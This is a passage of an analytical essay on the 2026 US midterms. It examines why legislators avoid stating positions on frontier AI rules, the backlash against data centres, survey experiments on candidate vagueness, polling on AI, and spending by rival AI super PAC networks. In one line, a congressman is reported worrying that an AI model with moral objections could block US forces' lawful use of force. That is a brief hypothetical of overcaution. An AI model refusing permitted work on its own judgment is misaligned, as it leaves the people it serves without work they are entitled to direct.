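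Senator Jon Husted of Ohio moved later and less far. As the state's lieutenant governor, he backed tax breaks for data centres and encouraged towns to build them. As a senator in 2026, he sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have stopped data centres from passing the cost of grid upgrades to households and small businesses. The bill did not pass, and in November he lost his seat to Sherrod Brown, whose advertisements had called him the "face of data centers." Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) presents such defeats as a verdict on the AI industry, but Republicans did badly in general that year, and Husted might have lost anyway.

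These reversals count against a simple version of the fear explanation, because they show that the industry's money does not keep politicians quiet when voters are angry enough. The companies that build frontier models also need data centres, so a politician who is afraid of their money should be careful about both. Yet Abbott and Shapiro turned against data centres in the middle of a campaign, despite the embarrassment of contradicting themselves, and Abbott did it while President Trump was defending data centres.

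Industry groups may still keep candidates quiet about frontier models if they punish support for safety rules but tolerate complaints about data centres. Ence Morse said that the AI political committees were themselves trying to work out what to say to voters who didn't want data centres near them. Such a group has little reason to attack a friendly candidate for criticising data centres, and may even prefer that the candidate do so.

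### Choosing a subject or avoiding one

These candidates may not be evading the issue. A campaign has room for a few subjects and picks the ones that voters raise. Seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own community, according to a Gallup poll that Newsweek cites, while far fewer people were asking about model approval. Governors can also act on data centres through permits and tax breaks, whereas approval of frontier models would be a federal matter. Page's theory of emphasis predicts the same behaviour even if candidates don't fear donors.

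This defence is persuasive for websites and advertisements, because candidates write them unprompted and leave out most subjects. The point about governors is less convincing when applied to candidates for Congress, who could vote on bills about frontier models but have no say over a county's building permits. Yet many of them talked about data centres.

The defence also overstates how alike the candidates were. In June 2026, Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and Graham Platner in Maine, Senate candidates whom Sanders had endorsed, had still not backed his moratorium on data centres, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). El-Sayed said he did not want to leave the policy to people who would impose no limits at all. Yet his website, according to Gizmodo, has a detailed section with specific measures against harm from AI and proposals for democratic control. In a closely fought state, he had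 taken positions on AI, the less popular subject, while holding back on data centres, the more popular one. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, backed a one-year moratorium.

Mathur initially classed about a dozen more Democrats as critical of AI than she did in the end. When she told them, their communications staff phoned, emailed and texted to say that their employers' views were more nuanced. Representative Dave Min of California, for example, had said at a public roundtable that without action on AI "we're going to have a revolution on our hands." His new statement praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before it mentioned safety and jobs. Mathur moved him and the others to the mixed category.

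The offices' staff would not have hurried to correct a journalist's spreadsheet if they had only been choosing which subjects to discuss. They wanted to avoid a reputation for opposing AI, even though the members' own words had suggested opposition. Only one Republican office asked Mathur for a change, and it wanted its member classed as more positive. The dozen Democrats may really have mixed views, since a person can fear unemployment and welcome new medicines. But Min's two statements differ in tone, and the milder one came after he learned that someone was keeping a record. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the AI industry's election spending obviously affects members of Congress, though neither he nor Mathur showed that it influenced these twelve.

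Brookings argues that people use the debate over data centres to express wider worries about AI, because a community can fight a building through local permits but has little influence over an AI company. A candidate who attacks data centres may therefore seem tough on AI to voters without saying how companies should build or release it.

### Identical silences

Scorecards that rate members' public records must decide how to treat members who have said little. Mathur left them out and concluded that views in Congress largely follow party lines. Newsweek rated every sitting member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and found that the parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The two scorecards may disagree partly because of timing, or because Mathur used a single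 category for views that Newsweek split into five. But if Newsweek gave middling scores to members who had said little, both parties' averages would move towards the middle, and the parties would look more alike than their outspoken members are.

Counting the candidates who mention frontier AI rules on their websites cannot show why the others are silent. Suppose a candidate mentions the rules if, and only if, voters in the district care about them, the candidate understands them, and the candidate isn't afraid to speak. Suppose also that these conditions are independent. If voters care in 20% of districts, 70% of candidates understand the rules, and 70% are unafraid, about 10% of candidates will mention them (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7). The share is the same if the 20% figure applies to understanding or to being unafraid, and the other two figures are 70%.

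Listening to members away from an audience might reveal what they don't know. Rep. Min's office posted an account of members of both parties gathering quietly to discuss AI. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal for AI systems to make pornographic images in someone's likeness. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model with moral objections could stop US forces from using lethal force. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran. These remarks suggest real interest and very different ideas of what the problem is, but they do not show whether the members have settled views. The account also isn't really private, since it was published on a congressional website.

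Grimmer's method offers a better way to tell whether members stay silent out of fear or indifference. A researcher could collect every member's press releases for the weeks around the September 2026 warnings and mark those that took a position on frontier models. The researcher would then need to compare members in the same week who had similar committee seats and voters but faced different amounts of hostile money, because a before-and-after count could not separate the effect of learning from the effect of attention.

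## Experiments and polls on how voters judge silence

Silence helps a legislator only if voters forgive it more readily than a position they dislike. This is hard to test in real campaigns, because candidates tend to be vague in front of audiences that don't mind vagueness, and voters learn more about candidates they already like. Political scientists have therefore run experiments in which they randomly give participants either a clear message or a vague one.

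### Vague answers

Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, asked 1,001 American adults in August 2007 to choose between pairs of invented candidates. The candidates took positions on government services such as health and education, on a seven-point scale from a large increase to a large cut. One candidate took an exact position. The other's position covered three points, for example by promising an increase without saying how much. Half the respondents saw candidates labelled with letters, and half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

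Respondents chose the vague candidate about half the time. To isolate the effect of vagueness, Tomz and Van Houweling also showed people similar pairs in which that candidate instead took a precise position at the middle of the original range. Compared with taking the precise position, being vague raised support by 0.8 percentage points for candidates without party labels and 2.1 points for those with them. The first gain could easily be chance, and the second is borderline statistically significant.

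Vagueness helped labelled candidates mainly among members of their own party, where it raised support by 5.3 points. It made no difference among members of the other party. Respondents guessed that a vague candidate from their own party stood about a third of a step closer to them than the middle of the range, but they did not significantly misjudge vague candidates from the other party. The 5.3 points amount to six people out of 114, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. If voters do the same with AI, a Democrat who wants strict rules and a Democrat who wants none may both assume that their silent senator agrees with them.

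Vague candidates did badly in one situation. When the clear candidate stood exactly in the middle of the vague candidate's range and neither had a party label, only 32% of respondents chose the vague one. With party labels, the two tied. This disadvantage matters most in primaries, where all the candidates have the same label. A candidate who might favour anything from voluntary rules to government approval could lose a primary to one who plainly supports required testing.

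What the rival said also mattered in Europe. In *Varieties of Ambiguity*, Nasr (2023) ran survey experiments in which about 22,000 people in 14 countries compared a party that had a clear position on European integration with one that did not. The unclear party used one of four tactics. It was vague, took two contradictory positions at once (ambivalence), flip-flopped from one position to another, or attacked its rivals' positions without giving its own. The British Labour Party, for example, was vague when it promised a "sensible deal" on Brexit without explaining how it would get one.

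Vagueness and ambivalence did better with voters than flip-flopping and attacks. Ambiguity helped a party when no rival offered what the voter wanted, but hurt it when a rival explicitly agreed with the voter. Avoiding a position on AI is therefore safest when both candidates do it, as Xavier Becerra and Steve Hilton did in California when neither would commit to Governor Newsom's safety guidelines. If one had endorsed them, the other would probably have started losing votes for being vague.

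Evidence from real elections is less favourable to vague candidates. An article on the LSE's blog reports that voters tend to feel more negatively about candidates with ambiguous positions, and argues that voters punish these candidates because they seem dishonest. The causation might run the other way, since people pay less attention to candidates they dislike and so find their positions less clear. But real voters also hear opponents complain about a candidate's evasions, which respondents in the experiments did not.

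### Positions that voters oppose

If voters punish candidates for stating unpopular positions, legislators have a reason to hide them. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, tested this with eight sitting state legislators, all Democrats from one Midwestern state. The legislators sent constituents letters on official letterhead, taking positions that the recipients did not hold, according to an earlier telephone survey. The issues included marijuana, the minimum wage and driver's licences for undocumented immigrants. A week after the letters arrived, interviewers called the constituents again without mentioning any connection to the letters.

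In the first study, one legislator's letters made recipients 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him on the issue than constituents who got no letter. Recipients who had disagreed with him beforehand also became more likely to approve of him. Some of that goodwill might have come from simply getting a letter, so every constituent in the second study received one. Some letters described only the legislator's services and local achievements, some added a position with a one-line justification, and some added a position with a full argument.

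The brief version moved opinion towards the legislator's position by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree). The full argument had no larger effect. Constituents who had opposed the position rated the legislator no lower than constituents who read a letter that took no position. Broockman and Butler could rule out an average fall in approval of more than about 0.03, also on a scale from 0 to 1.

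That limit is less reassuring because most recipients did not absorb the message. The letters raised the share who could correctly identify the legislator's position by only 11 to 14 percentage points. If the whole fall in approval came from those people, an average fall of 0.03 would mean that each of them lowered their rating by about a quarter of the scale. The experiment therefore shows that announcing an unpopular position by letter does little damage to a legislator's average approval, but it can't rule out a sharp reaction among the few who notice.

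Legislators can also soften a position once they have taken it. After a Senate vote effectively blocked an immigration reform bill, Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015), in *Explaining Explanations*, sent each of the 100 US senators two letters, one from a constituent who supported the reform and one from a constituent who opposed it. Senators were as likely to answer the constituent who disagreed with them as the one who agreed, and as likely to tell either one how they had voted. But when they replied to constituents who disagreed, they added other positions that those constituents would like. For example, a senator who had voted for reform would mention supporting more spending on border security.

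Grose and colleagues then showed such replies to ordinary people. Readers were more likely to support a legislator who added compensating positions than one who only explained the vote. They also often misreported the legislator's vote, even though it was stated in the letter. A senator who backs requiring government approval for frontier models could similarly answer a worried software entrepreneur by describing a plan to fund research. This works in a private letter, but an opponent would advertise only the vote.

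Both studies suggest that voters punish politicians only slightly for taking a position, but legislators may not know this. Those who worked with Broockman and Butler were surprised at how easily they had changed voters' opinions. The constituents whom legislators meet tend to be unusually interested in politics, so legislators may overestimate how firmly the average voter holds a view. Some legislators could therefore be staying silent on AI because they fear voters more than they need to, even in districts where no group is spending money.

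### Agreement on AI in both parties

Mayhew expected members of Congress to waffle when their constituents were divided, but constituents are less divided on AI than on most subjects. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026, and *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from earlier that month. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI* covers a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. That survey's question comes closest to asking about government approval of frontier models.

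| Opinion | All | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 76% | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
| Government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | 68% | 76% | 64% | Miami Herald |

Other polls had similar results. In May, nearly eight in ten registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*). In another survey, over half of voters opposed companies building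 superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

Many people who are optimistic about AI still want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive said the government had done too little to regulate it.

The share of people who want AI to slow down is less certain. In April, 44% of Americans said AI was developing too quickly (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026, *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas*). In mid-September, half of the voters in another poll said so (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*), and AP-NORC's 64% came two weeks later. Opinion may have shifted, but the figures don't establish a trend because different pollsters asked these questions of different groups.

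Hardly any question in these polls also mentions the possible drawbacks of regulation, such as a delayed medicine or a lead lost to China, and few people will tell an interviewer that they prefer innovation to safety. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but differed more about competition with other countries. A legislator who supported a particular law would have to defend those drawbacks, but one who said only that the government should do more about AI safety would be agreeing with most voters in both parties.

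### Why agreement makes so little difference

Voters might seem ready to reward that member. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. The advocacy group Tech Oversight Project polled Republican Representative Jay Obernolte's California district. In its June 2026 results, 43% of respondents said they would be less likely to support a candidate who favoured weakening the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk.

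But questions like these direct a voter's attention to AI, and the 43% probably include Democrats who would never have voted for Obernolte. The results are very different when people choose among all the issues in an election. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reported a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, in which AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%. On the eve of the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited an AP-NORC survey in which living costs also ranked well ahead of AI.

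This is consistent with the Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 42% of voters called limits on data centres very important or their most important issue, because a voter can call many issues very important but name only one as the reason for their vote.

Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district and 1% of them, or 1,000 people, choose on AI alone. If both candidates are silent, assume that these voters split evenly, 500 to each. If one candidate then backs stricter guardrails and 71% of the 1,000 agree, she gets 710 of their votes, a gain of 210. In general, her gain as a share of all votes is

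*w*(*p* − 0.5)

where *w* is the share of voters who choose on AI and *p* is the share of those voters who agree with her. Raising *p* from 71% to 80% would bring her gain to only 300 votes. Raising *w* from 1% to 10% would bring it to 2,100. The calculation leaves out people for whom AI is a second or third concern, so the real gain is probably somewhat larger. But even several hundred votes may matter less to a candidate than the money that a hostile super PAC could spend against her.

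Low salience also means that voters know little about where politicians stand. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 29% of likely voters were unsure whether they approved of the president's handling of AI, while 2% were unsure about his overall performance.

Quinnipiac asked voters which party would do a better job on seven issues. On AI, 16% had no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the others.

In a Quinnipiac poll, voters preferred the Democrats to the Republicans on AI by 42% to 29%. When AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer, 39% of adults chose it, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Neither party has a firm enough reputation on AI for voters to infer a silent member's position from it, so many partisans can keep assuming that their own candidate agrees with them, as Tomz and Van Houweling's respondents did.

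### Data centres on the ballot

Data centres became a much more important part of the AI debate in 2026. *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026) describes the campaign of William Lawrence, a Democrat running for the House in Michigan. He had not planned to campaign on data centres, but after he entered the race developers proposed four of them in the district, and voters kept raising the subject. He made opposition to them a main part of his platform and won his primary. In Ohio, Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican nominee for governor, said the spread of data centres was the second-biggest worry among the voters he met, after property taxes.

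The clearest evidence comes from 41 local ballot measures in November. According to Mills, voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped the centres. The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

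Voters decide a single question in a ballot measure, so their opinion on it counts in full even if they care more about grocery prices. In an election for office, that opinion competes with everything else they think about the candidates. This is how opponents of data centres could win 40 of 41 measures in the same election in which 1% of voters said AI had driven their choice. The measures were also held in places where data centres were already controversial, so the results overstate how strongly the whole country felt.

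Turning against data centres did not determine who won office. Greg Abbott and Josh Shapiro both did so before the election, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

### What the experiments leave out

There seems to be no published experiment that varies a candidate's position on AI. The nearest one varies the regulation instead.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) showed respondents pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose between policies, so their answers can't show whether they would punish a politician who declined to take a position.

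None of the four studies of politicians included a politician who refused to answer, either. The vague candidates in Tomz and Van Houweling's experiment ruled out more than half of the scale. That is realistic for most campaign talk. When Tomz and Van Houweling examined statements on tax levels in the 2007–2008 presidential debates, only about 1% gave no idea whether the candidate would raise, lower or keep the tax. They warn that voters might accept moderate vagueness but reject total vagueness. A legislator who says nothing about frontier AI for months is closer to the second case, which nobody has tested.

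The invented candidates also had no opponents to attack them. Gary Hart benefited from vagueness in the 1984 Democratic primaries until Walter Mondale asked him in a televised debate, "Where's the beef?" Politicians can also defend their vagueness. In 2007 Hillary Clinton refused to take a position on payroll taxes, saying it would be a mistake to negotiate before a bipartisan process had begun. A legislator could say the same about AI.

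Attack advertisements would probably change the results for clear positions too. Broockman and Butler caution that competing messages might alter the effects of their letters, which told only a small share of constituents something new about where their legislator stood. None of these studies tested anything like the $27 million that AI companies spent on a single House primary in Manhattan (Fortune, 2026). Spending on that scale could make far more voters aware of an unpopular position, or persuade them that a silent candidate was hiding one.

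## Campaign spending on AI in the 2026 elections

The Manhattan primary was the most expensive fight between two networks of super PACs, one favoring light regulation of AI and the other stronger safeguards. Both networks report their spending on federal candidates to the Federal Election Commission, so anyone can check which candidates they supported or opposed and compare those candidates' positions on AI.

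### The rival networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. It pays for Democratic races through its affiliate Think Big and for Republican races through another affiliate, American Mission. In October 2026 it added Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of a spending tracker run by the writer Molly White, the main committee raised $75.1 million, almost all of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them.

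Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported a much higher figure from the network itself, which announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Some of that may have been unpaid pledges, and some may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. White's combined total of $80.8 million for the committees that report to the FEC probably counts about $5 million twice, since NOTUS reported that Leading the Future supplied $5 million of the $5.5 million that Think Big raised in 2025.

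The rival network centers on a nonprofit, Public First Action, which is tied to one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. It said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave it $20 million on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. That condition limits campaign spending less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can spend Anthropic's gift on public education and other donors' gifts on campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to one of the super PACs.

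Reporters' common description of the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic is only roughly right. Leading the Future's OpenAI-linked money came from the Brockmans personally, and some employees of OpenAI and Google gave to Public First.

Meta instead set up super PACs for elections in the states, where most AI law was being made. Groups report that kind of spending to the states, so federal totals leave it out. Federal totals also leave out a contribution that WYSU (2026) reported, from Leading the Future to a PAC that supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

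Two trackers based on the same FEC filings give different totals for the federal races. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) used the news site Transformer's tracker and found $72.3 million of spending by 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted more regulation. White's tracker, as reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. It attributed $37.6 million to Leading the Future alone, almost $10 million more than Gage gives for the whole industry side. The gap probably comes from late reports and different decisions about which payments to count. By either measure, the groups that wanted more regulation spent roughly as much as the industry or considerably more.

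Outside groups reported spending $3.69 billion on the 474 House and Senate races of 2026, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), so the AI groups accounted for only about 2% of that total.

### The cryptocurrency model

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry funded in the 2024 elections, and the two share a strategist. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes a method in which an industry raises a very large fund, uses it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and gives to allies or possible allies in both parties.

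Fairshake's best-known target in 2024 was Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Banking Committee. It spent about $40 million against him, and after he lost it announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said the lesson for other politicians was that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career." But Brown could easily have lost without Fairshake's spending, since Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points that year and Brown lost by less than 4.

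Congress did pass a law that the industry wanted soon afterwards. In June 2025 the Senate approved rules for stablecoins by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour. This is consistent with the argument in White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, that much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress came from fear. However, 71 House Democrats had already voted for a broader crypto bill in May 2024, six months before Brown lost. Some of them may have had Fairshake in mind, because it had spent heavily against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary that spring. Others may have thought that some rules were better than none, and the votes alone do not show which motive legislators had.

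Fairshake's threat looked weaker after 2026. Brown, who had lost in a good Republican year, ran again in Ohio for the seat JD Vance had given up. This time it was a good Democratic year, and he won despite facing more opposing money than before, including $64 million from the crypto industry.

In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) argued that the crypto industry's campaign spending method does not work for AI. There are good reasons to agree. Few voters had strong feelings about crypto, so candidates gained little by opposing its donors, whereas most voters were already uneasy about AI. Crypto's opponents also had no fund of comparable size to defend the candidates Fairshake attacked.

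### The primary in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future made its first attack in a Manhattan district so Democratic that the primary decides who goes to Congress. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly, was among the candidates to replace Representative Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025.

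The network had named Bores as its target a month earlier. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was not close to being the frontrunner then, and thought the attention helped him. In polling for a rival's campaign, which Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported in the spring, Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, led with 25% and Bores had 11%. Prediction markets nevertheless favoured Micah Lasher, another Assembly member and Nadler's chosen successor.

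Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Schlossberg finished with 11%, Nina Schwalbe with 7% and George Conway with 6%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan*.

Everyone agrees that Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores. The figures for the money behind him range from $13 million to $19 million:

| Account | Spent for Bores | What it covers |
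|---|---|---|
| Sledge | about $13 million | The Public First network (his $21.3 million for both networks, minus $8.2 million against Bores) |
| Stan | about $15 million | Public First |
| City & State | about $18 million | Super PACs linked to Anthropic, plus one funded by Chris Larsen |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | All the super PACs that favoured AI safety |

Most of the difference comes from Larsen, a crypto billionaire who funded his own super PAC to support AI regulation. Accounts that include his spending give totals of $18 million or $19 million. The remaining gap of about $2 million between Sledge and Stan may reflect different dates or committees. The figure in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) is therefore the correct total for both sides, but it includes money that the two companies didn't spend.

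Even on the lowest of these counts, Bores had more than $1.50 behind him for every dollar against him, and he lost. He may still have done better than if the network had ignored him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). But the attack also prompted much of the help Bores received, so friendly advertising might have contributed more to his rise than voters' indignation did. Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI, including endorsements from Nadler and Hochul and $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Leading the Future's co-founder did not claim credit when Axios asked about the result.

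The primary is weak evidence of whether voters reward or punish support for AI regulation, because Manhattan Democrats had no prominent opponent of regulation to vote for. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, and after winning he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you."

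Leading the Future spent nothing against Lasher. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg the industry's message was that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without its input will become a target. White made a similar point in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). She said one junior member would have little influence on AI law, and that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates.

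If Kovacevich is right, legislators are punished for leading on AI safety rules rather than for supporting them. Bores was the law's lead sponsor and faced $8 million of attacks, while a co-sponsor who voted the same way won the seat. A legislator who supports safety rules but wants to avoid trouble would do best to co-sponsor someone else's bill. But a bill needs a lead sponsor, and the fewer people who volunteer, the more easily a super PAC can afford to attack each of them.

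### Safe picks and contested races

After the election, both industries could point to high win rates. A Fairshake spokesman said that its candidates had won 86 of the 93 races it spent in. White sorted the races by how competitive they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was already the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were in doubt.

Fairshake's overall win rate is weak evidence that its spending changed results. If the money had no effect, the 74 favourites won anyway, and the 18 doubtful races were coin tosses, Fairshake would have been expected to win 74 + 9 = 83 of 92 races, or 90%. By White's count, it won 84.

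AI groups also preferred safe seats in the general election. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of his analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, with 31% of that, or $2.3 million, going to competitive races. That $2.3 million is 4% of the two networks' combined $59.2 million, and Public First's general-election spending could account for the rest of the 5%. The final share is probably somewhat higher, because the groups kept spending until election day.

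Despite the 5% figure, Sledge reports that most of the groups' money in the primaries went to races whose outcome was in doubt, with Bores's race accounting for two-fifths of the total. In a one-party district, the primary effectively decides who wins the seat. Fox News reported that Leading the Future planned to spend $1.5 million on three candidates in reliably Republican House districts, all of whom faced primary challengers. Those seats would look like easy wins in the general election, although an outside group might have decided who held them.

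Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. It spent $5.2 million, by White's count, to support the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline," which probably hurt, but Republicans also did badly nationally. Democrats won both chambers and took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Leading the Future had spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, so the national swing would have damaged its record whatever voters thought of AI.

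The same swing made the record of groups on the other side look better. Gage counts 11 candidates whom Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed, and all 11 lost. The odds against this would be about 2,000 to one if the races were independent coin tosses, but a national swing towards the Democrats affects many races together, and the targets whose names are known were mostly Republicans. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) acknowledge in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results, even though they work for an organisation that wants more regulation. They cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, while larger shares named several other issues.

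Rogelberg concluded in June, after 35 elections, that AI companies were getting very little for their money. That seems right if their aim was to change who won. On The Intercept's podcast, Sledge suggested that the aim was instead to make a few friends in Congress who could stop regulation. Blocking a bill takes far fewer members than passing one, and a friend in a safe seat may serve for decades. A group with that aim would spend modest sums on likely winners, as Leading the Future mostly did. But by October, some of the group's best-known allies had doubts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

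### Advertisements that do not mention AI

Many of the advertisements AI donors paid for were about subjects other than AI. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the Republican candidate Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior." It praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination. In the Illinois primaries, AI and crypto groups spent millions on Democrats and often lost. Fortune (2026) reported that the groups' television advertisements and fliers only occasionally alluded to either industry.

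Besides the attacks on his law, Bores faced some advertisements about his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, although Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's backers.

The groups had an obvious reason to campaign on subjects other than AI. The polling firm Data for Progress surveyed over 3,000 people in three Midwestern states, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that candidate, according to Bot Mutiny. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll and wanted that result, but the other polls on AI make its direction believable.

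This helps explain why a legislator might be afraid to take a position that most voters share. The popularity of safety testing protects her only if the campaign against her is about safety testing. A super PAC can instead attack her weakest point, such as an old job, an unpopular vote or a missed tax payment. The attack can still deter her and her colleagues if they know it is about AI, even if voters don't.

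The reward works in the same way. Gober's advertisement told primary voters what they wanted to hear, that he was a loyal conservative, and the donors gained a potential ally without having to persuade anybody about AI. A voter who disliked AI could not have learned from the advertisement why the technology's developers were paying for it. Reporters can look up the source in FEC records, but even these do not contain everything. Leading the Future's affiliates paid more than $30 million through two new Delaware companies for services that ranged from advertising to consulting. In May, the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that this arrangement hid who did the work, but the commission had too few members to act. The organisation's later paper, *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), places the spending in a long line of corporate campaigns.

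### Which positions the groups punished

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against candidates, all of it against Bores, a Democrat running for federal office who supported AI regulation. The network did not attack the House members who sponsored federal safety bills. Attacks made up 22% of its spending, whereas Semblen found that 68% of all outside money in 2026 was spent against candidates.

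A smaller industry-friendly group, Alliance for a Better Future, did advertise against regulation in Kansas. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the group's advertisement supported Senator Roger Marshall and warned that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit." The advertisement cost about $81,000, and neither Ocasio-Cortez nor Sanders was running in Kansas.

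Candidates on the industry's side also faced attacks, which were usually cheaper and came mostly late in the campaign. Tomorrow Together began its $2.5 million campaign against Marshall and Jon Husted in October. The Public First network spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a Republican House candidate in North Carolina. Leading the Future had spent $509,000 supporting her in the primary. She lost to the incumbent, Don Davis.

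Opposing regulation therefore carried a risk too. Each of these campaigns spent far less than the $8.2 million spent against Bores, but together they targeted more candidates. Since the national swing helped to defeat most of those candidates, a cautious politician can't tell how much the AI advertisements contributed.

Buckhout's case is the clearest sign that silence on AI may not protect a candidate. Tech Oversight describes an advertisement that attacked her for an AI super PAC's support, not for anything she had said about AI. Super PACs act independently of candidates, so she could have disowned the support but not prevented it. A candidate who had never mentioned AI could face the same attack. In the worked example of the cross-pressured legislator, silence helped only because both sides left quiet candidates alone. No group seems to have attacked anyone simply for keeping quiet, but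 support from Leading the Future can link a quiet candidate to a position on AI.

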